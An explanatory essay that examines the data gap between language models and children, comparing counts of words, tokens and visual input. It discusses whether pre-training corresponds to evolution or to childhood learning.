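# Why neural networks need far more training data than people do, and what evolution has to do with it

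## The claim, and the terms needed to test it

A neural network is a computer program that learns from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer, and it usually needs many more examples than a person does. The difference shows up in games, driving and robotics, but people most often cite language. A teenager has encountered roughly a hundred million words. Developers train a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, on tens of trillions of tokens, which are units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. By these figures, the model appears to need over a hundred thousand times as much language as the teenager.

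Published estimates of the data gap vary widely. Frank (2023), in *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, found at least a 1,000-fold gap between the models of the time and very well-read adults, and up to a 100,000-fold gap between the models and children. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich (2026), in *Learning to Learn a Language*, put the gap at a million-fold. Hardly anyone disputes that the raw ratio is large, but it is less clear which quantities it compares.

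### What the usual comparison leaves open

Sample efficiency is a matter of how little data a learner needs to reach a stated level of performance on a stated task. To make that exact, let $n(T, e, S)$ stand for the smallest number of examples after which a learner that began in state $S$ performs task $T$ with an error of $e$ or less. A small $n$ means high sample efficiency. The data gap is then a ratio of two such numbers:

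$$\text{data gap} = \frac{n_{\text{network}}(T, e, S_{\text{network}})}{n_{\text{person}}(T, e, S_{\text{person}})}$$

$T$ and $e$ must be the same in the numerator and the denominator. The starting state $S$ cannot be, because nobody can start a network as a newborn or a person as a table of random numbers. Much of the disagreement about the gap is about which two starting states are fair to compare.

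The comparison of words with tokens specifies none of the three. Both figures are the amounts supplied, not the smallest amounts that would have been enough. The two learners also ended up with different abilities. The puzzle in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026) is why models require so much more data to achieve basic linguistic competence. But a model trained on trillions of words has much more than basic competence, and how many words it would have needed for only the basics has to be measured separately.

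The choice of task also matters. Frank points out that researchers often test language models on complex reasoning and children on simple tasks with plenty of help, so some of the apparent gap may come from the tests. He doubts that the tests explain all of it, because adults pass most of the models' tests after encountering far less language. Even for the same small models, whether a change in the data helps can depend on the test. *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (2026) held the training set at 100,000 words and found that drawing those words from more children improved the prediction of unseen speech but produced no clear trend on a test of grammar.

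The value of $n$ depends on the starting state. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says a teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. That is $n$ for a learner who starts at sixteen. If we count from birth, $n$ becomes something like 90,000 waking hours, several thousand times as much. Patel allows for this and still finds a gap of three or four orders of magnitude between the teenager and self-driving cars, which may be right. But comparing the 20 hours with a car's whole training history mixes two starting states.

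### How a language model learns

A neural network consists of a fixed pattern of arithmetic and a list of adjustable numbers called parameters, of which a large model has billions or more. In the network's starting state, before training, the parameters are random.

In training, the network takes a stretch of text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. The program then compares these probabilities with the actual next token to calculate a penalty, called the loss, which training reduces. For language models, the loss is the average surprise at the next token. If the network gave the actual token a probability of 1/4, the surprise is $-\log_2(1/4)$, or 2 bits, and at a probability of 1/1,024 it is 10 bits.

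Next the program calculates, for each parameter, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and how steeply. It moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta}$$

Here $\theta$ is a parameter, $L$ is the loss on the current batch of text, and $\eta$ is a small step size. This procedure, called gradient descent, is repeated for each batch in the collection. The steps are small because a big change that improves predictions on one batch can worsen them on others.

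Pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, uses gradient descent to teach a model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Nobody has to label the text, because the correct answer for each prediction is the token that actually comes next.

In post-training, developers keep changing the parameters, using example answers written by people, people's ratings of the model's output, and tasks, especially in mathematics and programming, that a program can check. The model attempts each checked task many times, the checker picks out the correct attempts, and training makes those more probable. Patel calls this a kind of synthetic data generation. It works only if the model already has some chance of producing a correct solution. He puts the number of attempts at hundreds to thousands per task, whereas a student might do a textbook problem once or twice. Whether a thousand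 attempts at one problem count as one example or a thousand depends on whether $n$ counts problems that came from outside or practice attempts.

The remaining kind of learning changes no parameters at all. A user puts a few examples of a new task into the model's input, and the model carries on the pattern. This is in-context learning. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich isolated it in an unusually clean way. They trained a network only on artificial sequences, each from a different randomly generated process, so that it had never met a word of any human language. Then they froze the parameters and fed it Wikipedia in six languages. At first the loss was 8 bits per byte, which is what it costs to spread one's bets evenly over the 256 possible bytes. After a million bytes it had fallen to between 0.9 and 2.4 bits, depending on the language. Whatever the network had picked up about English by then,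 it had picked up in context. (Predicting bytes well is some way short of understanding or conversing, and the result is about prediction.)

When a trained model masters an unfamiliar notation from three examples in its input, $n$ is three if we count only those examples, or several trillion and three if we also count its training data.

### One network, two starting states

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured how much the starting state can reduce the data a network needs. They trained a network of 40 million parameters on the programming language Python, once from random parameters and once after pre-training on ordinary text. With 300,000 characters of Python, the pre-trained network reached a loss that the random one would have needed roughly 1,000 times as much Python, or some 300 million characters, to reach. $n$ differed about a thousandfold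 even though the network design, the task and the target loss were the same.

Their experiments covered many sizes of network and of data set, and where Python was scarce a simple formula fitted the results:

$$D_T = k \, (D_F)^{0.18} \, N^{0.38}$$

$D_F$ is the Python supplied, $N$ the number of parameters, $k$ a constant of about 19,000, and $D_T$ the extra Python that a network starting from random parameters would have needed to do as well. For the example above, the formula gives a $D_T$ of about 140 million characters, which is closer to 500 times the Python supplied than to 1,000 times, so the ratio is accurate to perhaps a factor of two. This ratio, which measures the advantage of pre-training, falls by a factor of about 6.6 for each tenfold increase in the Python supplied to reach a lower loss.

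With plenty of Python, pre-training can even make the final result worse. Among the smallest networks, with around a million parameters, those that started from random values ended up better than the pre-trained ones. The pre-trained networks never caught up, even with ten or a hundred times as much Python as a network of that size can make much use of. Hernandez and colleagues therefore found no finite value of $n$ for reaching the randomly initialized networks' loss from the pre-trained state. They suspect that pre-training had made the parameters too hard to change, though they did not test whether better tuning would fix this.

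The pre-trained network was about a thousand times more sample-efficient than its twin if we don't count the 24 billion characters of text used in pre-training. If we do count them, it used about 80 times more data than its twin to reach the same result. Both figures are valid answers to different questions, like the 20 hours and the 90,000 hours for the teenager.

A later study, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), offers a formula in which all three quantities are visible. It gives the loss after $p$ steps of pre-training and $f$ examples of the new task as

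$$L(p,f) = (A p^{-\alpha} + G) \, f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $E$ is the loss that no amount of data removes and $G$, the transfer gap, measures how far the pre-training material differs from the new task. Solve for $f$ and the result is an expression for $n$:

$$f = \left( \frac{A p^{-\alpha} + G}{L - E} \right)^{1/\beta}$$

The number of examples needed depends on the task, which sets the constants, the target error $L$, and the starting state $p$. More pre-training lowers $f$, but only as far as $G$ allows, so even a vast amount of pre-training on the wrong material leaves something to learn. The formula breaks down at $p = 0$, the random start. It also implies that more pre-training never hurts, but it did hurt the smallest networks in the Python experiments.

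### Priors

The starting state contributes a prior to learning, meaning whatever makes a learner favour some hypotheses before it has seen the data. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) calls much the same thing "inductive biases" and explains that every learner needs them because any finite set of examples fits many solutions. Something other than the examples must therefore determine which solution the learner adopts.

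A prior can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose 1,024 equally likely rules could explain a puzzle, and each example eliminates half of those remaining. A learner needs ten examples to narrow them to one, or three if its prior has already cut the list to eight. But if the true rule is not among the eight, no number of examples will help. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich describe a child's prior about language as "wide enough to admit any of them, narrow enough to learn one."

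Real priors seldom rule out a hypothesis entirely. Bayes's rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the data if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the products so that they add up to one. A hypothesis with a prior probability of one in a million can still become the most probable, given enough data in its favour.

A prior can come from evolution, from the design of a network, or from earlier learning. *Structural priors for data-efficient language learning* (2026) treats earlier training as a way to reach parameter values from which a network learns language more easily than from random ones. So it makes little sense to ask whether neural networks have weak priors without specifying the stage of training. *Whither symbols* takes the models' need for so much data as evidence that they lack human-like biases. That inference is fair for a network at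 the start of pre-training but much weaker for the same network at the end. The paper also notes that pre-trained networks can have entirely different biases from networks that start from scratch.

### Size, cause and consequence

Discussions of the data gap tend to conflate three questions: how large it is, what causes it, and what follows from it. Measuring the gap does not establish its cause. Frank lists three possible causes, which could all operate at once: constraints that evolution built into human minds, the sights and sounds that accompany the words children hear, and the social interaction in which they hear them. Carstens-Behrens and Fröhlich assert at the outset that the gap is due to how much prior knowledge each learner brings. Their experiment shows that training can put a useful prior into a network, but not that the lack of one accounts for the whole gap.

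The third question is the easiest to answer by accident, because the definition of intelligence alone can decide it. Patel mentions one definition that equates intelligence with sample efficiency, so a large gap would make the models unintelligent whatever they can do. He also points out that very wasteful training can still pay when a company spreads its cost over billions of uses.

People can agree that the raw ratio is enormous and still draw opposite conclusions from it. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects someone to find a learning algorithm so much more efficient that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system from scratch. Yarrow Bouchard, in *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*, counts data efficiency among six open problems in basic research and infers that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as competent as a human at thinking,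 planning and learning, is very unlikely within five to ten years. A 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong accepts neither conclusion, arguing that most of the gap disappears once one compares like with like. They disagree mostly about the second question, so that question needs the most work.

The first step is to count what a person and a model have each encountered. The next is to decide what evolution corresponds to in a machine's training and calculate how much the genome can pass on, which limits how much of the gap inheritance can explain. Experiments follow, first with people and machines on the same unfamiliar task, then with networks that get no more language and video than a child does. Attempts to reduce the data networks need come after that, either through size, repetition and extra computation or by building in something like what evolution may have supplied. The last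 question is whether current training can reach human-like general intelligence.

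## Counting what a person and a model have each been shown

### Words heard and read

Nobody has recorded everything a person hears between birth and adulthood, so every estimate of the total is extrapolated from a sample. For young children, researchers usually put a small recorder in the child's pocket for a whole day and use software to estimate how many words adults speak nearby. These recordings give a few million adult words a year up to the age of four. The LessWrong post that disputes most of the data gap extends this rate to age 12 and gets tens of millions. The software doesn't count words from television or other children, and few four-year-olds read, so the real total for a teenager is presumably higher. *Bigger is not always better* (Wilcox, Hu and colleagues, 2025) puts the total at under 100 million words by the onset of adolescence for children growing up in the United States.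 Wilcox, Hu and colleagues also run the BabyLM Challenge, a contest to train language models on 100 million words or less, which is the source of the round figure of 100 million words by about age 13.

Some people hear and read far more language than others. Frank uses a million words a month as a soft upper bound on the speech around a child, and a tenth of that for children who grow up with little talk. By age 20, the low rate adds up to about 30 million words and the high rate to 200 million. Reading two or three books a week from childhood onwards raises the higher total to about 400 million. The essay *AI Learning Efficiency* gives an outer limit of 105 million words over four years, assuming a child hears 100 words a minute for twelve hours every day. The essay calls that assumption ludicrously high.

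A child at Frank's lower bound has heard about six million words by age five. Frank points out that such a child can still learn the rules of a new board game at school, so well under ten million words are apparently enough for that kind of ability.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears or reads 2,000 words an hour, and arrives at about 200 million tokens by adulthood. But eighteen years contain roughly 100,000 waking hours, which gives 200 million *words*, or about 270 million tokens at three quarters of a word per token. The mistake is harmless here, since no estimate of this kind is accurate to within a third, but mixing up units can cause much larger errors when the count includes sensory data.

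### Tokens in a training set

Some developers of open models publish the size of their training sets. The LessWrong post lists 14.8 trillion tokens for DeepSeek-V3, 15 trillion for Llama 3.1, 36 trillion for Qwen 3 and 40 trillion for Llama 4 Scout. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have used more. The companies with the strongest closed models mostly keep their figures secret, so Patel's range for them, tens to hundreds of trillions, is an outside estimate. In *World Models*, the computer scientist Yann LeCun (2026) takes 30 trillion as typical. A person reading 250 words a minute for nine hours a day would need about 400,000 years to read that much text.

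The table below converts the models' tokens into words and divides them by the words a person has met.

| Person | Words met | Model trained on 15 trillion tokens | 40 trillion | 100 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child of 5 with little talk around them (Frank) | 6 million | 1.9 million times | 5 million | 12.5 million |
| Adult of 20 with little talk and no books (Frank) | 30 million | 380,000 | 1 million | 2.5 million |
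| 13-year-old (BabyLM) | 100 million | 110,000 | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| Adult (Patel) | 200 million | 56,000 | 150,000 | 380,000 |
| Keen reader of 20 (Frank) | 400 million | 28,000 | 75,000 | 190,000 |

The ratio changes by a factor of almost 70 depending on which person is chosen, and by less than seven depending on which model. A writer can get a ratio of 30,000 or a million by choosing which person and model to compare.

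Patel describes the difference as "close to a million fold", which fits only the top of his range. In his units, 10 trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000, and 100 trillion gives 500,000. A full million would take 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest training set in the published list. The LessWrong post understates the difference. It puts a 12-year-old's 100 million words about four orders of magnitude below a frontier training set, but its own figures give at least five.

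### Repeats and replay

The size of a training set is ambiguous unless one also knows how many full passes, or epochs, the model made through it. A model that makes four passes through 10 trillion distinct tokens makes as many predictions as one that makes a single pass through 40 trillion. According to the LessWrong post, training on the same text for up to four passes lowers the loss almost as much as training on an equal total amount of fresh text.

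People get repeats as well. The recorder in the pocket counts "put your shoes on" every morning, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* notes that children will watch the same video hundreds of times. All the human figures above count exposures, including repeats, so dividing a model's *distinct* tokens by them would mix two kinds of count.

Memory makes this harder. The hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory, replays recent experiences, and each replay might teach the brain something without any new data coming in. One could argue that a person's effective training set is many times larger than anything a recorder picks up. Byrnes, commenting on the LessWrong post, disagrees. Someone who is going over yesterday in his head is not paying attention to his senses, so on Byrnes's view the replay takes the place of new data and does not add to it. (That seems right for daydreaming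 and less so for sleep, when there is hardly any input to replace.)

His other example is AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, by his count in over 40 million games. If 100 of those games were enough to learn the rules and the program could have simulated the rest internally, Byrnes would find that interesting, but he would still want to know about the 40 million. It makes sense to report both the number of examples from outside and the number of times the learner went over them. For people, only the first number is available, because nobody can yet count a person's mental replays.

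### What comes in through the eyes

Words are a small part of the information a child receives. When someone points at a striped, horse-like animal and says "zebra", the child already knows about animals and needs only the label. A model trained only on text has to work out what a zebra is from the words that tend to appear near "zebra". According to the LessWrong post, most of the learning behind a child's vocabulary happens without words, so counting words leaves it out.

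LeCun has made the best-known attempt to put a number on the missing part. LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, multiplied the fibres in the two optic nerves by an assumed data rate and by a four-year-old's 16,000 waking hours, or 57.6 million seconds:

$$2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ bytes/s} \times 57{,}600{,}000 \text{ s} \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

That is 1.15 petabytes. A language model of the time was trained on about 10 trillion tokens, which at two bytes a token is 20 terabytes, less than a fiftieth as much.

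Two years later, in his 2026 slides, LeCun changed most of the inputs. He assumed that each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten, and that the language model is trained on 30 trillion tokens at three bytes each. That gives the child about 115 terabytes and the model 90. He still concludes that a four-year-old has seen more data than a language model, but the child's total is now less than 30 per cent larger.

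The lower rate per fibre agrees with the best-known measurement. In *How Much the Eye Tells the Brain*, Koch, McLean and colleagues (2006) used an electrode array to record signals from a guinea-pig retina while showing it various types of motion in natural scenes. Live Science reported their calculation that the retina's 100,000 ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, send roughly 875,000 bits a second. The human retina has about ten times as many of these cells, which suggests a rate of some 10 million bits a second, or about 10 per fibre, compared with LeCun's original figure of 80.

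This number is still rough, because the rate depends on the species, the type of cell and what the animal is looking at. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* gives averages of 13 and 21 bits a second for two groups of guinea-pig cells, but only two to three for rabbit cells responding to flashes of light.

The LessWrong post reworks LeCun's sum with the measured rate and extends it to age 12. It takes a million fibres per eye at 10 bits a second, and multiplies by 1.2 for the second eye, not by two, because both eyes see mostly the same scene. Twelve years contain about 200 million waking seconds:

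$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \text{ bits/s} \times 1.2 \times 200{,}000{,}000 \text{ s} = 2.4 \times 10^{15} \text{ bits}$$

The child's visual input comes to 300 terabytes. How this compares with a model's training data depends on whether we count the storage the text takes up or the information it contains. If a model's vocabulary has about 65,000 tokens, storing one takes 16 bits, because $2^{16} = 65{,}536$. The 40 trillion tokens in the training set then take up 80 terabytes, and the child's visual input is about four times as large. But most of those bits are predictable from the text that came before. The post assumes four characters per token and one bit of new information per character, so each token carries only four bits of new information and the whole training set 20 terabytes. By that count, the child's visual input is 15 times as large.

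Fifteen is probably still too high, but it is the better of the two figures because the rate from the retina is also meant to measure information. The four bits per token exclude everything a good reader could predict from the earlier text. The retina removes much less of what is predictable. For example, it sends the bedroom wall again today even though the wall was the same colour yesterday. The post acknowledges that it has not allowed for this longer-term repetition, and according to *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, there is so much of it that the raw rate is meaningless.

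### Where to measure, and in what unit

The answer also depends on where along the path from eye to brain one counts. The review *The restless brain* estimates that about 10 billion bits a second fall on the retina, a million leave it, and only 10,000 reach layer IV of the primary visual cortex, where the signal from the eyes arrives. The forum post *Data and “tokens” a 30 year old human “trains” on* counts at the photoreceptors, the light-sensitive cells at the back of the eye. It multiplies 130 million of them by ten signals a second and gets 153 petabytes by age 30. (Its 30 years also include every night's sleep.)

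The estimates compared below are all based on 200 million seconds of waking time up to age 12, and 40 trillion tokens of text at four bits per token.

| Where the count is made | Bits per second | Visual input by age 12, relative to the text |
|---|---|---|
| Light falling on the retina (*The restless brain*) | 10 billion | 12,500 times |
| Photoreceptors (*Data and “tokens”*) | 1.3 billion | 1,600 times |
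| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 200 times |
| Optic nerves (Koch and colleagues' rate, adjusted for two eyes) | 12 million | 15 times |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | about the same |
| Layer IV of visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | one eightieth |

The brain can learn only from what reaches it, so the top two rows are the wrong place to count. Choosing among the other rows is harder, because much of the compression happens in circuits that the child did not have to learn. Whether to count that compression as data is part of the question of what evolution supplied.

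The number of tokens a person takes in through the senses depends on how sensory data is converted into tokens. Patel puts everything a person senses up to adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens. At four bits a token, the optic nerves alone would deliver 600 trillion tokens by age 12, thousands of times as much. Models that handle pictures also convert them into tokens, and *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* reports that attempts to measure the information in an image, video or sound usually arrive at the equivalent of a few hundred or a thousand tokens. One picture a second, at 300 tokens each, makes 60 billion tokens by age 12. That is within Patel's range, and a training set of 40 trillion tokens is almost 700 times larger.

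The LessWrong post claims that a child's non-verbal input, counted in a multimodal model's tokens, plausibly matches or exceeds a frontier training set. However, its appendix counts bits, not tokens. Counted in tokens, the child's input falls short of the training set at one picture a second, and even at ten pictures a second with a thousand tokens each.

Hours of video are a cruder unit, but they can be counted for both people and models. Byrnes points out that anyone who counts what sighted people see should also count the pictures and video in the models' training data. One example in LeCun's 2026 slides is V-JEPA 2, a network that learns from unlabelled video. It trained on a million hours, about 60 times as many as a four-year-old has been awake.

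### People who cannot see or hear

The intelligence of blind people suggests that the large amount of visual data sighted people receive is not what makes them intelligent. Patel says that blind and deaf people may lack skill with the missing sense but have the same general intelligence as everyone else. Byrnes says much the same of people born blind and of deafblind people, except where a task directly needs the missing sense. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the narrower claim that deaf and blind people do much worse on language tasks, but their fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal.

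The strength of the objection depends on how much data the other senses deliver. Byrnes thinks, from memory, that more than 99 per cent of the brain's sensory data is visual. A blind 12-year-old would then have had at most 3 terabytes, about a seventh of the information in the text of a large training set. If such a child can reason as well as any other, the abundance of visual data cannot be the explanation. The LessWrong post supposes instead that hearing, touch, balance and the sense of the body's position might double the total. The blind child would then still have about 15 times as much data as the model, and the objection would lose most of its force. Both figures are guesses, and the amounts of data they imply for the blind child differ a hundredfold.

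Patel adds that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language and are still fully intelligent. But he doesn't estimate how many signs they see. Signs count as words, and someone in a household where everyone signs may see a great many.

Deaf people also differ greatly in how early they get a language. A deaf child of signing parents has one from birth, but a deaf child whose family doesn't sign may go for years with little usable language, and people who get their first language late often have lasting trouble with grammar. So the claim that deaf people develop normally is too broad. Children who go without language for years still see as much as other children, and the visual data apparently doesn't make up for the missing language. If we add optic-nerve bits to language tokens and call the sum "data", we assume that one can replace the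 other, and these cases suggest that it can't.

This evidence counts against the sheer volume of visual input as the explanation, but it doesn't show that a mind could do without senses altogether. A blind child can still touch and move things, and hears people talk about what is in the room. It remains possible that a modest amount of contact with the world makes language much easier to learn.

### Paying for breadth

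A large model also learns much that no teenager knows. Wilcox and colleagues note that training text from the internet tends to include dozens of languages, and that 17 per cent of Llama 3's training set was computer code. Part of the data therefore gives the model knowledge that the teenager doesn't have, and a fair count would exclude it.

We can at least limit how much of the gap code and multiple languages could explain. Taking the code out of 15 trillion tokens leaves about 12.5 trillion. If the rest were divided equally among 50 languages, each would get about 250 billion tokens, or 190 billion words. That is about 1,900 times the 100 million words a 13-year-old has encountered in one language. An equal split also favours this explanation, because real training sets lean heavily towards English. Accounting for code and languages might therefore shrink the gap from a factor of a hundred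 thousand to a couple of thousand, but no further.

Facts are much harder to count. Fifteen trillion tokens are about as many words as 28,000 of Frank's keen readers have met between them by age 20. If a model knew everything those people know, it could be called as efficient as the group. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* doubts that any living person would come near a language model on a quiz as broad as the tests developers use, and that is probably right. But a model could beat any one person on such a quiz and still know far less than 28,000 people do together. Those people would also have a great deal of knowledge in common, and much of what each of them learned, such as how a particular family gets on, appears in no training set. To make a serious estimate, one would have to list what a model knows and then work out how many people it takes to know everything on the list.

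Patel avoids the problem by asking how much teaching a new skill takes once the learner already has broad knowledge. An educated programmer does not need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language. But he says AI companies employ at least hundreds of experts for each skill they want to add, to write example answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. If breadth explained the whole gap, adding a narrow skill to a model that already knows so much should take little teaching.

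This is a good argument, but his evidence is mostly job advertisements and the revenue of firms that sell such data. These show how much data companies buy, which may be much more than they need. A more direct test is to remove the breadth by training a model on one language and only about as many words as a child encounters, as entrants to the BabyLM Challenge do.

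## Deciding what evolution corresponds to in a model's training

Every count so far starts at birth for the person and at random parameters for the model. But natural selection had acted on the person's ancestors for hundreds of millions of years before that birth, so the size of the data gap depends on what evolution corresponds to in the model's training. If it corresponds to pre-training, the trillions of tokens are part of the model's starting state, as the genome is part of the newborn's, and $n$ includes only the data the model learns from afterwards, whereas if pre-training corresponds to childhood, $n$ includes those trillions of tokens as well.

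### Selection and gradient descent side by side

The AI researcher Quintin Pope describes one round of evolution in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*. A generation of animals is born, and each animal learns throughout its life but loses everything it learned when it dies. Some animals leave more offspring than others, which slightly shifts the balance of genetic traits in the species. The next generation then starts learning from scratch.

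Selection keeps or discards whole genomes. If an animal has keen eyes and a weak stomach, the number of offspring it leaves doesn't show which gene helped and which did harm. Sexual reproduction shuffles the two genes into different animals, where their effects show up separately, but this takes many generations. Each step of gradient descent gives far more information about what to change. The largest version of Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters, so each batch of text produces 405 billion separate corrections, and the next batch starts from the corrected network.

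| | Natural selection | Learning in one lifetime | Pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | The mix of genes in a population | The connections in one brain | The parameters of one network |
| What counts as success | Surviving offspring | Correct predictions, and rewards such as food | A high probability for the actual next token |
| Feedback | One number of offspring per animal | A constant stream from the senses and from innate reward circuits | A correction to every parameter after every batch |
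| What the next round starts from | Genes, without any learned connections | The same brain a moment later | The same network with its new parameters |
| Where the data come from | Wherever the animals happen to live | The learner's own actions, and parents and teachers | Text that people wrote and developers selected |

Pre-training looks much more like a lifetime than like evolution in what changes and in what carries over to the next round. The objective and the data fit the comparison with a lifetime less well. A baby who drops a spoon to see what happens chooses what she learns from next, whereas a model in pre-training has no influence on the text it gets.

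In *The Darwinian mind of the machine* (2026), the linguists van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro argue that training a language model is a form of evolution. They complain, with some justice, that debates about these models mix up maturation, learning and evolution. In maturation, an innate faculty unfolds once the child hears speech, much as a body grows once it gets food. Learning depends entirely on what the learner encounters. They define evolution as blind variation and environmental selection in populations across generations. In their account of training, the random starting parameters supply the variation, each step of gradient descent is a small mutation, and prediction error determines what survives.

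Gradient descent doesn't fit their own definition of evolution. It isn't blind, because it calculates the direction of every change from the error. It also has no population. They say the population is the space of all possible parameter settings, but settings that no computer has ever held can't compete.

Their comparison of timescales doesn't help. They say one person would need 2,855 years to read the training material for GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, and that this approaches an evolutionary timescale. The figure came from ChatGPT, but it is about right for 500 billion tokens at 250 words a minute without sleep. That is only about 140 human generations, while their own estimate for the evolution of language is tens to hundreds of thousands of years. They also claim that a model goes through more "generations" of selection than there have been in the history of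 life. If each training step counts as a generation, a large model goes through only a few million, even with 15 trillion tokens, because it trains on batches of several million tokens. Bacteria that divided just once a day for two billion years would have gone through 700 billion generations.

One of their warnings is valid even if we don't call training evolution. A model's mastery of a point of grammar after trillions of tokens doesn't prove that a child could learn it from 100 million words without innate help.

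### Culture as a second inheritance

Humans have a way round the loss of learning at death. Adults pass on part of what they know, so the next generation has better material to learn from. Pope estimates how much this speeds things up. If a brain makes two updates a second and a generation lasts 20 years, one person's brain makes about 1.2 billion updates in the time that natural selection makes one. Suppose that only one ten-thousandth of what people learn survives in the culture:

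$$\frac{2 \text{ updates/s} \times 630{,}000{,}000 \text{ s}}{10{,}000} \approx 126{,}000$$

Culture would then advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution. This estimate assumes that one update of a brain contributes as much as one generation of selection. Nobody has measured how much either contributes, though Pope thinks the brain's update probably contributes more. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, culture would still advance a hundred times as fast.

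Pope was arguing against the forecast of a "sharp left turn", in which the abilities of AI systems suddenly leap ahead as those of humans once did. He attributed the human leap to culture, which preserved some of what brains learned when nearly all of it had previously been lost with each generation. AI developers don't train millions of models for billions of steps each, then delete them all and keep only a slightly better training recipe, so they have no waste on that scale to eliminate.

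Culture matters to the data gap because it changes how much a learner can get from one example. In *Richard Sutton*, a 2025 interview with the computer scientist, Patel uses a case from the anthropologist Joseph Henrich. Hunting a seal in the Arctic takes many steps, from making the bait to preparing the meat so that it doesn't poison anyone, and nobody could reason them all out alone. A young hunter who copies his elders gets the results of generations of trial and error, but a count of his data doesn't include those trials. A count of the model's data doesn't include them either, because the people who wrote the text had already done the experimenting.

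So culture counts as data for both people and models, not as something evolution supplied. If anything, it favours the model, which gets more of the written record than anyone could read. In the October 2025 interview *Andrej Karpathy*, Patel put a version of this to Karpathy, an AI researcher who used to run Tesla's self-driving programme. Karpathy partly agreed, but said that models get human culture and have none of their own, since no model writes a book for other models to read and build on.

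### Pre-training in place of evolution

Karpathy does think that pre-training plays evolution's role in another respect. *Animals vs Ghosts* (Karpathy, 2025) calls it "our crappy evolution". His example is a newborn zebra, which can run after its mother within a few dozen minutes. If its brain started from random connections, it would only twitch, so its DNA must encode a powerful starting state. In his view, much of what people call learning in animals is maturation, and most of the rest is fine-tuning of something that already works. A network with billions of parameters also needs a usable starting state, and since nobody is going to rerun evolution, developers get one by pre-training on internet documents.

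This is reasonable as a claim about what pre-training is for. A network with random parameters almost never does anything worth rewarding, so reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial, error and reward, has little to learn from. In his early years at OpenAI, Karpathy worked on an agent meant to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse, but rewards were too rare for it to learn. Developers now build such agents on top of language models, which already have useful representations of what is on the page.

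Patel objected that pre-training supplies knowledge itself, whereas evolution must mostly supply a way of acquiring it, because a genome is far too small to specify every connection in a brain. Karpathy agreed with much of this, but replied that pre-training both fills the network with facts and builds circuits for spotting and continuing patterns, including the circuits behind in-context learning. Only the circuits resemble what evolution passes on. He suspects that the facts get in the way, and would like to remove most of them and keep what he calls a "cognitive core".

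If some of the tokens stand in for evolution and the rest for schooling, only the schooling should count towards $n$. Nobody knows how to divide them. If half of a 15-trillion-token training set stands in for evolution, the other half is still over 50,000 times the words a 13-year-old has met. For the schooling to be only ten times the child's words, evolution's share would have to be more than 99.99 per cent. That could be true if pre-training mostly builds general machinery for learning, but the zebra example is weak evidence for such a large assumption.

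Humans are also less developed at birth than zebras. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador says that people spend at least ten times as long learning as other animals do. But he thinks a child starts with circuits "primed and ready to learn language", whereas an AI system has to learn everything from scratch.

### Pre-training as childhood

In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, Byrnes compares evolution, which produced a learning program, to the engineers who write one for a neural network. On his account, the genome corresponds to the code that builds and trains the network, learning within a lifetime corresponds to training, and the way an adult thinks and acts corresponds to the trained network.

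He expects people to keep writing the learning algorithm because automated search works best for programs that are very complicated but take little compute to run. An image classifier is a good example, because it has to capture details such as the shape and colouring of trucks but can run thousands of times a second. Learning algorithms, by contrast, rest on a few fairly simple principles, and a single run can occupy a supercomputer for weeks, so a search that had to try millions of them would take far too much compute. People invented the learning algorithms in general use, even where a search has set some of their adjustable values.

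Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro come close to the same mapping without meaning to. They call a network's design a "digital genome" because it limits which solutions training can find. If engineers have already supplied the genome, then gradient descent corresponds to the learning a person does within a lifetime.

How well childhood corresponds to a model's training depends on how much of the brain has to learn its job after birth. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026), Byrnes proposes that over 90 per cent of the human brain by volume, including the cortex, the striatum and the cerebellum, starts out like a randomly initialized network. Its signals are of no use to the animal until it has learned something. Other parts, including the brainstem and the hypothalamus, work from the start.

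Parts of the brain that start out useless are not blank slates. According to Byrnes, the genome still supplies rules for how connections change, rules for turning inputs into outputs, a large-scale wiring plan, and settings such as the speed of learning, which can differ between regions and change with age. Programmers supply all of these for an untrained neural network.

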